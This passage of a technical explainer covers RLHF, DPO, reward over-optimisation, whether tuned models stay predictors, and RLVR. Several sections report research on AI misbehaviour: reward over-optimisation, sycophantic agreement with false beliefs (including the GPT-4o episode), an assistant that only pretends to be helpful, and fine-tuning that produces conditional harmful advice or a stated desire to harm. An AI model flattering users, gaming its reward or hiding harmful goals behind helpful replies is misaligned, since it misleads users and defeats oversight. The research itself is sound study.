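The developer trains π to make this probability high for pairs in which people chose A. In the example with β = 1, the probability of the explanation rose from 0.05 to 0.42, a log ratio of 2.13, while the probability of naming a drug fell from 0.70 to 0.29, a log ratio of −0.87. The difference between the log ratios is 3, which equals the gap between the two rewards.

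*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and the two-stage method reach the same result when the reward model and the tuned model can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Its experiments show a gap between the two methods in practice. The researchers tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise text, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with human-written ones.

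| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| DPO on the fixed comparisons | 49.7% |
| The same, with a second pass | 52.2% |
| DPO on new samples, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% |
| DPO on new samples, starting from the first DPO model | 59.3% |

For the last two rows, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text. A reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair, so the gain required no new human judgements. The researchers' preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which makes it easier to train a good reward model than a good summarizer from a limited set of comparisons. They found evidence against several other explanations but could not rule them out. The experiment used small models and one task, and another model judged the results.

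**Best-of-N sampling**, with the reward model as the scorer, leaves the language model unchanged. This is the easiest method to try, but every answer takes N times the computation. Its KL cost has a formula. If a reply scores higher than a fraction u of the starting model's replies, best-of-N makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the replies that best-of-N returns gives

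KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. The formula assumes ties are rare, so with only three possible replies the true value is lower.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. In the example, it returns the explanation about half the time when N = 14, and would do the same if that reply's reward were 30 instead of 3. A reply with a starting probability of zero never appears in the sample, however large N is.

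### Practice in 2025 and 2026

RLHF remains the main way to tune models to people's preferences, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025). But few developers would now follow the 2022 recipe step by step. Language models do much of the rating, often by applying written principles, because their judgements cost far less than people's. Many developers use DPO, or a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value network and compares each reply's score with the average for several replies to the same prompt. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often supplies the reward.

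Developers often combine several rewards. OpenAI described its 2025 process for ChatGPT as fine-tuning on replies written by people or by existing models, then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Developers can also choose the weights badly, as the GPT-4o update showed.

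Shapira and colleagues see rules and AI raters as a possible way to avoid inheriting human raters' preference for agreement. Whether this works depends on how the AI rater was trained, since one trained on human preferences may also favor agreement.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and pushing its score too high can make replies worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any reply without human help, they could track the gold score throughout.

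The gold reward at first rose along with the proxy's and then fell while the proxy's kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or N of about 150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

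Ordinary noise in the scores makes the gains smaller than they look. If a proxy's errors vary as much as true quality does, a reply that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. But if the noise is well-behaved, it never turns gains into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

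Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the tuned model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

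DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The 2022 curves left open how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain over the starting model is at most roughly

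σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(pM)})

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), a larger budget brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-N means sampling about ten times as many replies. The ceiling itself rises slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

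Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best gain from best-of-N closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to M fitted badly, at 0.571. The data are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root specifically. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The tests selected and reweighted replies from an unchanged model, so it is an open question whether the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

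Both experiments treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so they measure how far a proxy departs from its rater but not the rater's own mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, human approval kept rising while accuracy stayed flat, so a chart of approval alone would have made the run look successful.

### Warning signs and what to change

The reward model's score nearly always rises during training, so it can't show when to stop. A developer needs at least one measure that the training doesn't optimise, such as new human comparisons or questions with known answers.

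| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, but people no longer prefer the newer replies | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint, and stop sooner or raise β in the next run |
| The reward model and people often disagree about current replies | The replies no longer resemble its training data | Collect comparisons of current replies and retrain it |
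| Replies keep getting longer without getting better | The reward model treats length as quality | Add comparisons in which the shorter reply is better |
| Raters approve more answers, but no more of them are correct | Raters miss the errors | Give raters more time, tools or expertise, or check answers by program |
| The model gives up right answers when a user objects | The reward favours agreement | Use raters who did not write the prompts, and penalise agreement with false claims |
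| The reward hardly rises | β is too high, or good replies are too rare | Lower β, or fine-tune on good examples first |

Raising β and stopping early both limit the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw. If Gao and colleagues' result holds for a given system, the two are nearly interchangeable, and saving checkpoints during one run takes less compute than repeating the run with several values of β. Raters can then compare outputs from the saved checkpoints, unlabelled and in random order. A checkpoint that wins 55 per cent of 400 comparisons against the previous one is two standard errors above an even split, which is reasonable evidence of progress, though the same share of 100 comparisons could easily be luck.

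Fresh comparisons correct the reward model because they cover the kinds of reply that the model has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances from successive rounds add up to d. Splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·ln k to the final gold reward. With b = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds add about 0.7 standard deviations of the gold scores. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Fresh labels from the same raters will also contain whatever mistakes those raters tend to make.

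To limit flattery, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps a tuned model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than its starting model did. In the example of the cold, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the agreeing reply's lead. They have not trained a model with this exact penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty requires a program that recognises agreement, even when it is implied, and a model may learn to get around that program too during training. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over poor behaviour even when user trials look good.

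## Whether a tuned model is still a predictor

If a user asks a base model for someone's birth date 50 times, the share of samples naming each date approximates the model's predicted probability that such a text continues with that date. After RLHF, the same model may give one date every time. It may still be predicting text, but of a narrower kind, or its probabilities may no longer be predictions. The difference matters to the user, to anyone who wants a tuned model to imitate customers or voters, and to anyone who expects it to behave like a predictor in untested situations.

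The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that a tuned model is still a predictor, whose distribution is the pre-trained one updated on some condition, such as "a helpful expert wrote this reply". The alternative is that tuning produces an agent, which chooses its output to achieve a goal. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues judged the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can make a model safer by choosing a safer condition. This would not work on an agent, because it would keep pursuing its goal whatever condition the developers had in mind.

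### Reward as evidence

The optimum of training with a KL penalty, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, has the same form as Bayes' theorem. Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian update by adjusting one distribution until it is close to the exact answer.

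The simplest condition is a yes-or-no rule, such as a ban on swear words. Conditioning on this rule gives every reply that contains a swear word a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the other replies unchanged. Sampling until a reply follows the rule has the same effect.

Graded rewards can work in a similar way. Take the three replies to the question about antibiotics for a cold, and suppose a rater would call them helpful with probabilities 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. If each reward is the logarithm of that probability and β = 1, the optimum is exactly the distribution of replies the rater has approved. A lower β counts the same approval more than once, as if more raters had independently approved the reply.

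| Evidence | Names a drug | "See a doctor" | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One approval (β = 1) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Two approvals (β = 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Ten approvals (β = 0.1) | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Over 0.999 |

A weak penalty therefore still gives an update, but one that matches much stronger evidence than the rater supplied. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the model would end up producing only the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

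The formula fits any tuned model π that gives every reply some probability, because such a model is the exact optimum for the reward β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. Even an agent's replies to a fixed set of prompts can therefore be written as an update of the base model. The hypothesis that a tuned model is still a predictor is testable only if it specifies a fairly simple condition and implies that the model will behave in new situations as the base model would under that condition.

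### Where training departs from the update

Real training runs rarely reach the optimum. Developers often stop early, and the resulting model can reply differently from one at the optimum even if both earn the same average reward. Korbak and colleagues add that a network may be unable to represent the exact updated distribution. Their theory also doesn't explain some observations, such as why reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

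Tuned models also tend to produce less varied text, which researchers call mode collapse. The direction of the KL divergence helps explain this. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to text that people write, but tuning minimises KL(π‖π*), which mainly penalises the model π for writing text that is rare under the target π*.

Suppose the target gives two equally good explanations a probability of 0.5 each, and the model always writes the first. KL(π*‖π) is then infinite, but KL(π‖π*) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, dropping the second explanation lowers the training objective by 0.07 units of reward. Once the model has stopped writing the second explanation, training rarely samples it, so it is unlikely to come back.

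The model would lose some variety even at the optimum, because a low β amplifies small differences in reward. But two replies with equal rewards should keep the same ratio of probabilities they had before tuning. If one of them disappears, training has failed to reach the optimum.

### Which condition the model has learned

Even an exact Bayesian update can leave it unclear what the model has been conditioned on. A sincerely helpful assistant and one that only pretends to be helpful may give the same replies to every training prompt. Those replies are then equally good evidence for both, so the update doesn't change their relative odds. If the sincere assistant was 100 times as probable before training, it is still 100 times as probable after a million examples. The odds can change only if training includes prompts on which the two would behave differently.

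The context of an example affects what a model learns from it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, review experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests later expressed a desire to harm people. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect. The conditioning view predicts this, because unrequested security flaws suggest a malicious or careless author, while requested ones suggest an obliging one. The experiments used example replies rather than a reward, so they are less informative about RLHF.

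A model can also learn a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, so ordinary tests can miss it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model tuned only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of conversations with a rude user.

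Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which reward training might produce an agent rather than a predictor. First, a model needs some machinery for planning to predict people well, since people plan. Training on a narrow task could keep that machinery and discard the rest of what the model uses to predict. Second, an agent may be simpler than a tuned predictor. A prompt supplies its condition from outside, but a tuned predictor has to store the condition in its weights, which could take more information than storing a simple goal and working out what raters want. Mixing in pre-training text or using a KL penalty makes the first outcome less likely, since the model must still be able to predict. Both are theoretical arguments about what training might favour, not observations.

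### Overconfidence and sameness fit both views

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it assigns a 70 per cent probability are right about 70 per cent of the time. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was early evidence that tuning can harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

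In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the test to open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest, while many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO.

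One explanation for why pre-trained models are calibrated starts from the cross-entropy loss. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions it gets right 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Pre-training should lead to such easy improvements if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Fine-tuning that rewards good replies does not necessarily encourage the same correction.

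The theory also predicts that written reasoning can harm calibration even without tuning, because the model can't yet predict where its reasoning will lead. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was usually right but made up a fairly small share of the samples.

Overconfidence does not show that a tuned model has stopped being a predictor. Suppose a base model gives a birth date a probability of 0.6, and the date has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the reward is 1 for that date and 0 for every other, the exact update at β = 0.5 raises the model's probability to 0.92, but the date's chance of being right is still 0.6. A different reward can improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) did this without lowering accuracy, using a reward based on the model's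 own confidence in its tokens.

Measurements of variety are similarly ambiguous. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts. With an RLHF model, an average of 60 of the 100 replies shared an identical phrase a little under half a sentence long, and about a quarter shared one as long as a sentence. These phrases tended to appear in the same order, like the headings of an outline. When each model continued its own text, the RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model, but on human-written text the two were about equally uncertain.

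Li and colleagues suggest that the fixed phrases help a model write long, coherent replies by making its later text easier to predict. They think agents in general need to know roughly what they will do next. But a predictor conditioned on well-organised answers would produce similar outlines, so the repetition alone cannot show which kind of system wrote them.

### Predicting other people's words and choices

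If tuning exactly conditioned a model on "a helpful assistant wrote this reply", its predictions of an encyclopedia article should hardly change. Li and colleagues found that these predictions got worse after tuning. They compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and chat. The RLHF models had a higher next-token loss, even on chat data of the kind used to tune assistants. Training both the RLHF and base models further on each kind of text did not generally close the gap.

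This counts against exact conditioning, but it is weak evidence that the model has a goal. The usual KL penalty applies only to the model's replies to training prompts, so it doesn't prevent predictions of other text from getting worse. The models are also old, and newer training methods may preserve more of the original ability.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of base and tuned models on how well they predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The players bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, then read off its probabilities for the possible choices. In each comparison, the better predictor was the model whose probabilities correlated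 better with the actual choices.

| Task | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

Prompt format did not explain the difference. Base models won about five times as often as tuned models, whether both received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat format. When models were asked to predict what a human would do in two of the games, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons.

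The result reversed when there was no history to take into account. Tuned models were the better predictors 4.1 times as often as base models on one-shot games and 2.2 times as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. The researchers conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards how people ought to act. Such predictions work well in simple games but miss the retaliation and bluffing that develop over several rounds.

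Conditioning on approved text would produce a shift towards approved behaviour. But a flexible predictor should set that condition aside when the prompt asks about somebody else, and these models mostly didn't. The counts are also a limited guide for users because they show which model predicted better but not by how much. Another limit is that the people were playing against language models, although in most of the games they had not been told so.

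### A character from pre-training

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a version of the conditioning view called the persona selection model. They suggest that a model learns during pre-training to write in the voices of many kinds of character, including real people, fictional people and machines, and that post-training (all the tuning after pre-training) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user chatting with a tuned model is mostly dealing with that character.

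If this is right, the ingredients of the Assistant should already exist in the base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in OLMo-3-7B. For each trait, they averaged the network's internal numbers while it wrote text with the trait, then subtracted the average for text with the opposite trait. Adding this difference, called a persona vector, to the network's internal numbers makes its text show more of the trait.

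Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, and vectors from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the fully tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect, and the evil and sycophantic vectors lost strength mainly during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that a simple classifier could detect emotional content with equal accuracy from the internal numbers of base and tuned models.

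These results are good evidence that tuning reuses what pre-training built, but weaker evidence that the tuned model is only a predictor, because an agent that developed from a predictor would probably reuse the same parts. Marks and colleagues also caution that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

*Story Imprinting* tested which characters influence the Assistant. The researchers fine-tuned a model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which helpful advisers began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive advisers began talking about crows. (A second set of stories swapped the animals.) In ordinary chats, the Assistant showed the helpful advisers' quirk about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive advisers' about 10 per cent. When the model was instructed to be dismissive, the dismissive advisers' quirk became the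 more common one. A base model fine-tuned on the same stories gave broadly similar results, though the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed in text like that used in pre-training.

The researchers think this complicates the persona selection model. The stories contain no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and the pre-training data is unlikely to have contained a character who mentions bees when told not to do something, so selection from existing characters can't be the whole explanation. The results fit a predictor that has learned a new pattern about helpful people and applies it to the Assistant because the Assistant resembles them.

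### Evidence that separates the two views

In one of the clearest tests, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user promised an easy probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

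A pure predictor of the user's words should not favour either side of the coin. The result is therefore strong evidence against the strict view that fine-tuning is just conditioning, a view Marks and colleagues call somewhat too strong. The result does not establish that the model is an agent with its own goal. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's preferences may carry over into other text the model writes, which would also fit the tuned models' poor predictions of people in games.

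Behaviour outside the chat format, however, suggests that a tuned model is still a predictor. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as part of a data file from a programming notebook. Tuned models usually continue such text much as base models do, whereas an agent with a goal that applied everywhere would have some reason to pursue it there too. There are exceptions. Even outside a conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the beginning of instructions for making anthrax.

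Tuning also adds some new things to a model. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1 per cent of the features in a tuned model were new, and such features often concern refusals or the chat format. In another study, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability. Conditioning cannot add anything new, since it only reweights what the model could already write.

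The evidence so far suggests that a tuned model mostly predicts one character, though it has some new abilities and the character's preferences affect other text. All of these test results can be explained without a separate goal, but the tests could miss an agent that behaved like the Assistant during every test. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make tuned models less like their base models, though they saw no clear sign during 2025 that the persona selection model was becoming less useful.

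### When to use the base model

| Purpose | Model to try first | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how likely an answer is to be right | Base, answering directly | Compare confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Simulating people who react to one another over time | Base | Predict real choices that were not in the prompt |
| Predicting simple one-off choices | Tuned | The same |
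| Producing many different drafts | Base | Count distinct ideas in 50 samples |
| Giving one useful reply | Tuned | Measure accuracy or ask users |

To check calibration, a user can take a few hundred questions with known answers, sample the model's answer to each one many times, and group the questions by the model's confidence. If the model is about 80 per cent confident on 50 of them, it should get about 40 right, give or take 6. Only 30 would be clear evidence of overconfidence. The test should use the same kind of question and style of answer as the real task.

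Many commercial models are available only in tuned form. If the provider reveals token probabilities, users can adjust the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as widely used. They choose the temperature that makes confidence best match accuracy on a set of test questions. This corrects general overconfidence but adds no information about which answers are right.

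It also helps to ask the question in several ways. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that wording affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model. When asking a tuned model to judge an answer, it helps to present the answer as someone else's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer shown as their own earlier output than in the same answer shown as the user's.

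The two models can divide creative work. For example, the base model can write 50 story openings, many of them poor, and the tuned model can pick out the best few and edit them.

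## Training the written reasoning itself

Developers train written reasoning with reinforcement learning by having the model write a chain of reasoning, checking the final answer, and making the chains that led to correct answers more probable. When a program checks the answers, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a standard way to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

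The program usually checks only the final answer, so a chain of reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck, or through two errors that cancel, gets the same reward as a sound one.

### One GRPO update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each chain against other chains for the same question. Suppose a model writes eight chains for a word problem, and two end with the right answer.

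1. The checking program gives the two correct chains a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
2. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
3. Each chain's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 for a correct chain and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one.
4. The training program makes every token of the correct chains more likely, with weight 1.73, and every token of the wrong chains less likely, with weight 0.58.

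To see the effect, imagine a model that makes only one choice. It picks a right method with probability 0.25 and a wrong one otherwise, so the log odds of the right method are ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. If the log odds rise slightly, the log probability of a right choice rises by 0.75 times as much, and that of a wrong choice falls by 0.25 times as much. The average push on the log odds is therefore

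(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43

A step size of 1 raises the log odds to −0.67 and the probability of the right method to 0.34. Real training takes much smaller steps, and each one also changes how the model answers other questions.

Every token in a chain gets the same advantage. When a correct chain contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the update makes that mistake more likely. The update also makes the good early steps of a wrong chain less likely. Training still works over many chains because good steps appear more often in chains that succeed.

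*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the advantages for any number of correct chains. The advantages for a group of eight are as follows.

| Correct chains | Advantage of a correct chain | Advantage of a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
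| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large weight, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every chain fails. If each chain succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. This is 99 per cent when p is 0.5, 15 per cent when p is 0.02, and under 1 per cent when p is 0.001. GRPO, like RLHF, can therefore hardly reinforce outputs that the model almost never produces.

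### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on written solutions. The model's single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or from about 5 problems to about 23.

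The rewards depended only on the answer and its format, yet the chains of reasoning grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked and revised its steps. For DeepSeek-R1, its more polished reasoning model, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on example chains before reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding reasoning about open-ended requests

No program can check a meal plan or an essay outline. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, therefore kept the written reasoning but used a reward model trained on human preferences, as in RLHF. The model reasoned before replying, and the reward model scored only the reply. The researchers used about 7,500 requests from real conversations.

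Each model trained this way has a counterpart trained with the same method and reward but without the reasoning. This table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks after GRPO.

| Starting model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned first | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned first | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned first | 35.8 | 44.0 |
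| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned first | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Bhaskar and colleagues summarise the gain as 3 to 7 points, though the averages in the table differ by 3.3 to 8.2. Asking the untrained base models to reason first did not help, so the benefit came from training. Reasoning learned from mathematics alone carried over poorly to chat and creative writing, where models of similar size that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics did much worse.

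The gains on the chat benchmarks show that the language models used as judges preferred the replies, which doesn't mean the replies were more accurate. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, three of the four models that began with fine-tuning scored 1.6 to 5.5 points lower than their matched counterparts. Over-optimisation is as much a risk here as in ordinary RLHF.

### Whether training adds ability or makes it reliable

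With training, a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts may learn to solve it almost every time. This makes an existing ability reliable, which researchers call sharpening. Training might also enable a model to solve problems it practically never solved before. Researchers try to distinguish the two effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Sharpening raises pass@k for small k but not for large k, while new ability should raise it for large k too.

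A softmax gives every possible chain of reasoning some probability, so an ability can only be called new relative to some number of attempts. For a user who can make ten attempts, raising the success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two is in practice a new ability, even though the base model could have written the solution.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions, allowing up to 256 attempts per problem in many tests. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with more attempts and sometimes overtook them. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read some of the base models' chains of thought that reached correct answers, and found valid reasoning even on hard problems. They concluded that current RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions it could already write, and can make it lose some of them.

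*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Luck may explain part of the base model's recovery. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. The researchers graded only the final answer, and the base model had more chances to guess it because it gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Guessing is unlikely to account for most of a score of 62 per cent, but it could have added some of the last 10 or 20 points.

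In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

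The base model could already solve all 29 problems some of the time. A lucky guess could explain an occasional success in 64 attempts, but not an average success rate of 23.5 per cent on a single attempt. The result is clear but narrow, because it covers only 29 problems and GSM8K is easy. The model may have more to learn on harder problems.

Du and colleagues also found that learning the answer format can look like learning to reason. After a short training run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score under strict grading, which required the right answer in a set format, rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent. The share of replies in that format rose from 9 to 53 per cent, while the score under lenient grading, which ignored format, changed much less. But another 2,000 training steps raised the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so short runs may understate how much training can improve reasoning.

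### Results that suggest new ability

#### Training before the model has seen solutions

The order of training may matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RLVR to checkpoints saved along the way. For the checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent.

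On later checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues compared RLVR alone with RLVR after supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. After fine-tuning, RLVR raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which is consistent with sharpening. Without fine-tuning, RLVR raised both. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RLVR only refined them.

The largest k was 32, which is too small to settle the dispute. In the AIME results above, the trained model was still more than 8 points ahead at k = 64, but its lead had disappeared by k = 256. RLVR also rewarded the correct format directly, while the base checkpoints had to pick it up from eight examples in the prompt. This difference could raise the trained model's pass@k at every k. Lucky guesses are a smaller concern, because a GSM8K answer can be any number and 32 attempts are few.

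Some early training runs also failed to improve, and the reported scores leave them out. On the harder MATH problems, RLVR alone was less effective than supervised fine-tuning.

#### A curriculum with help from a teacher

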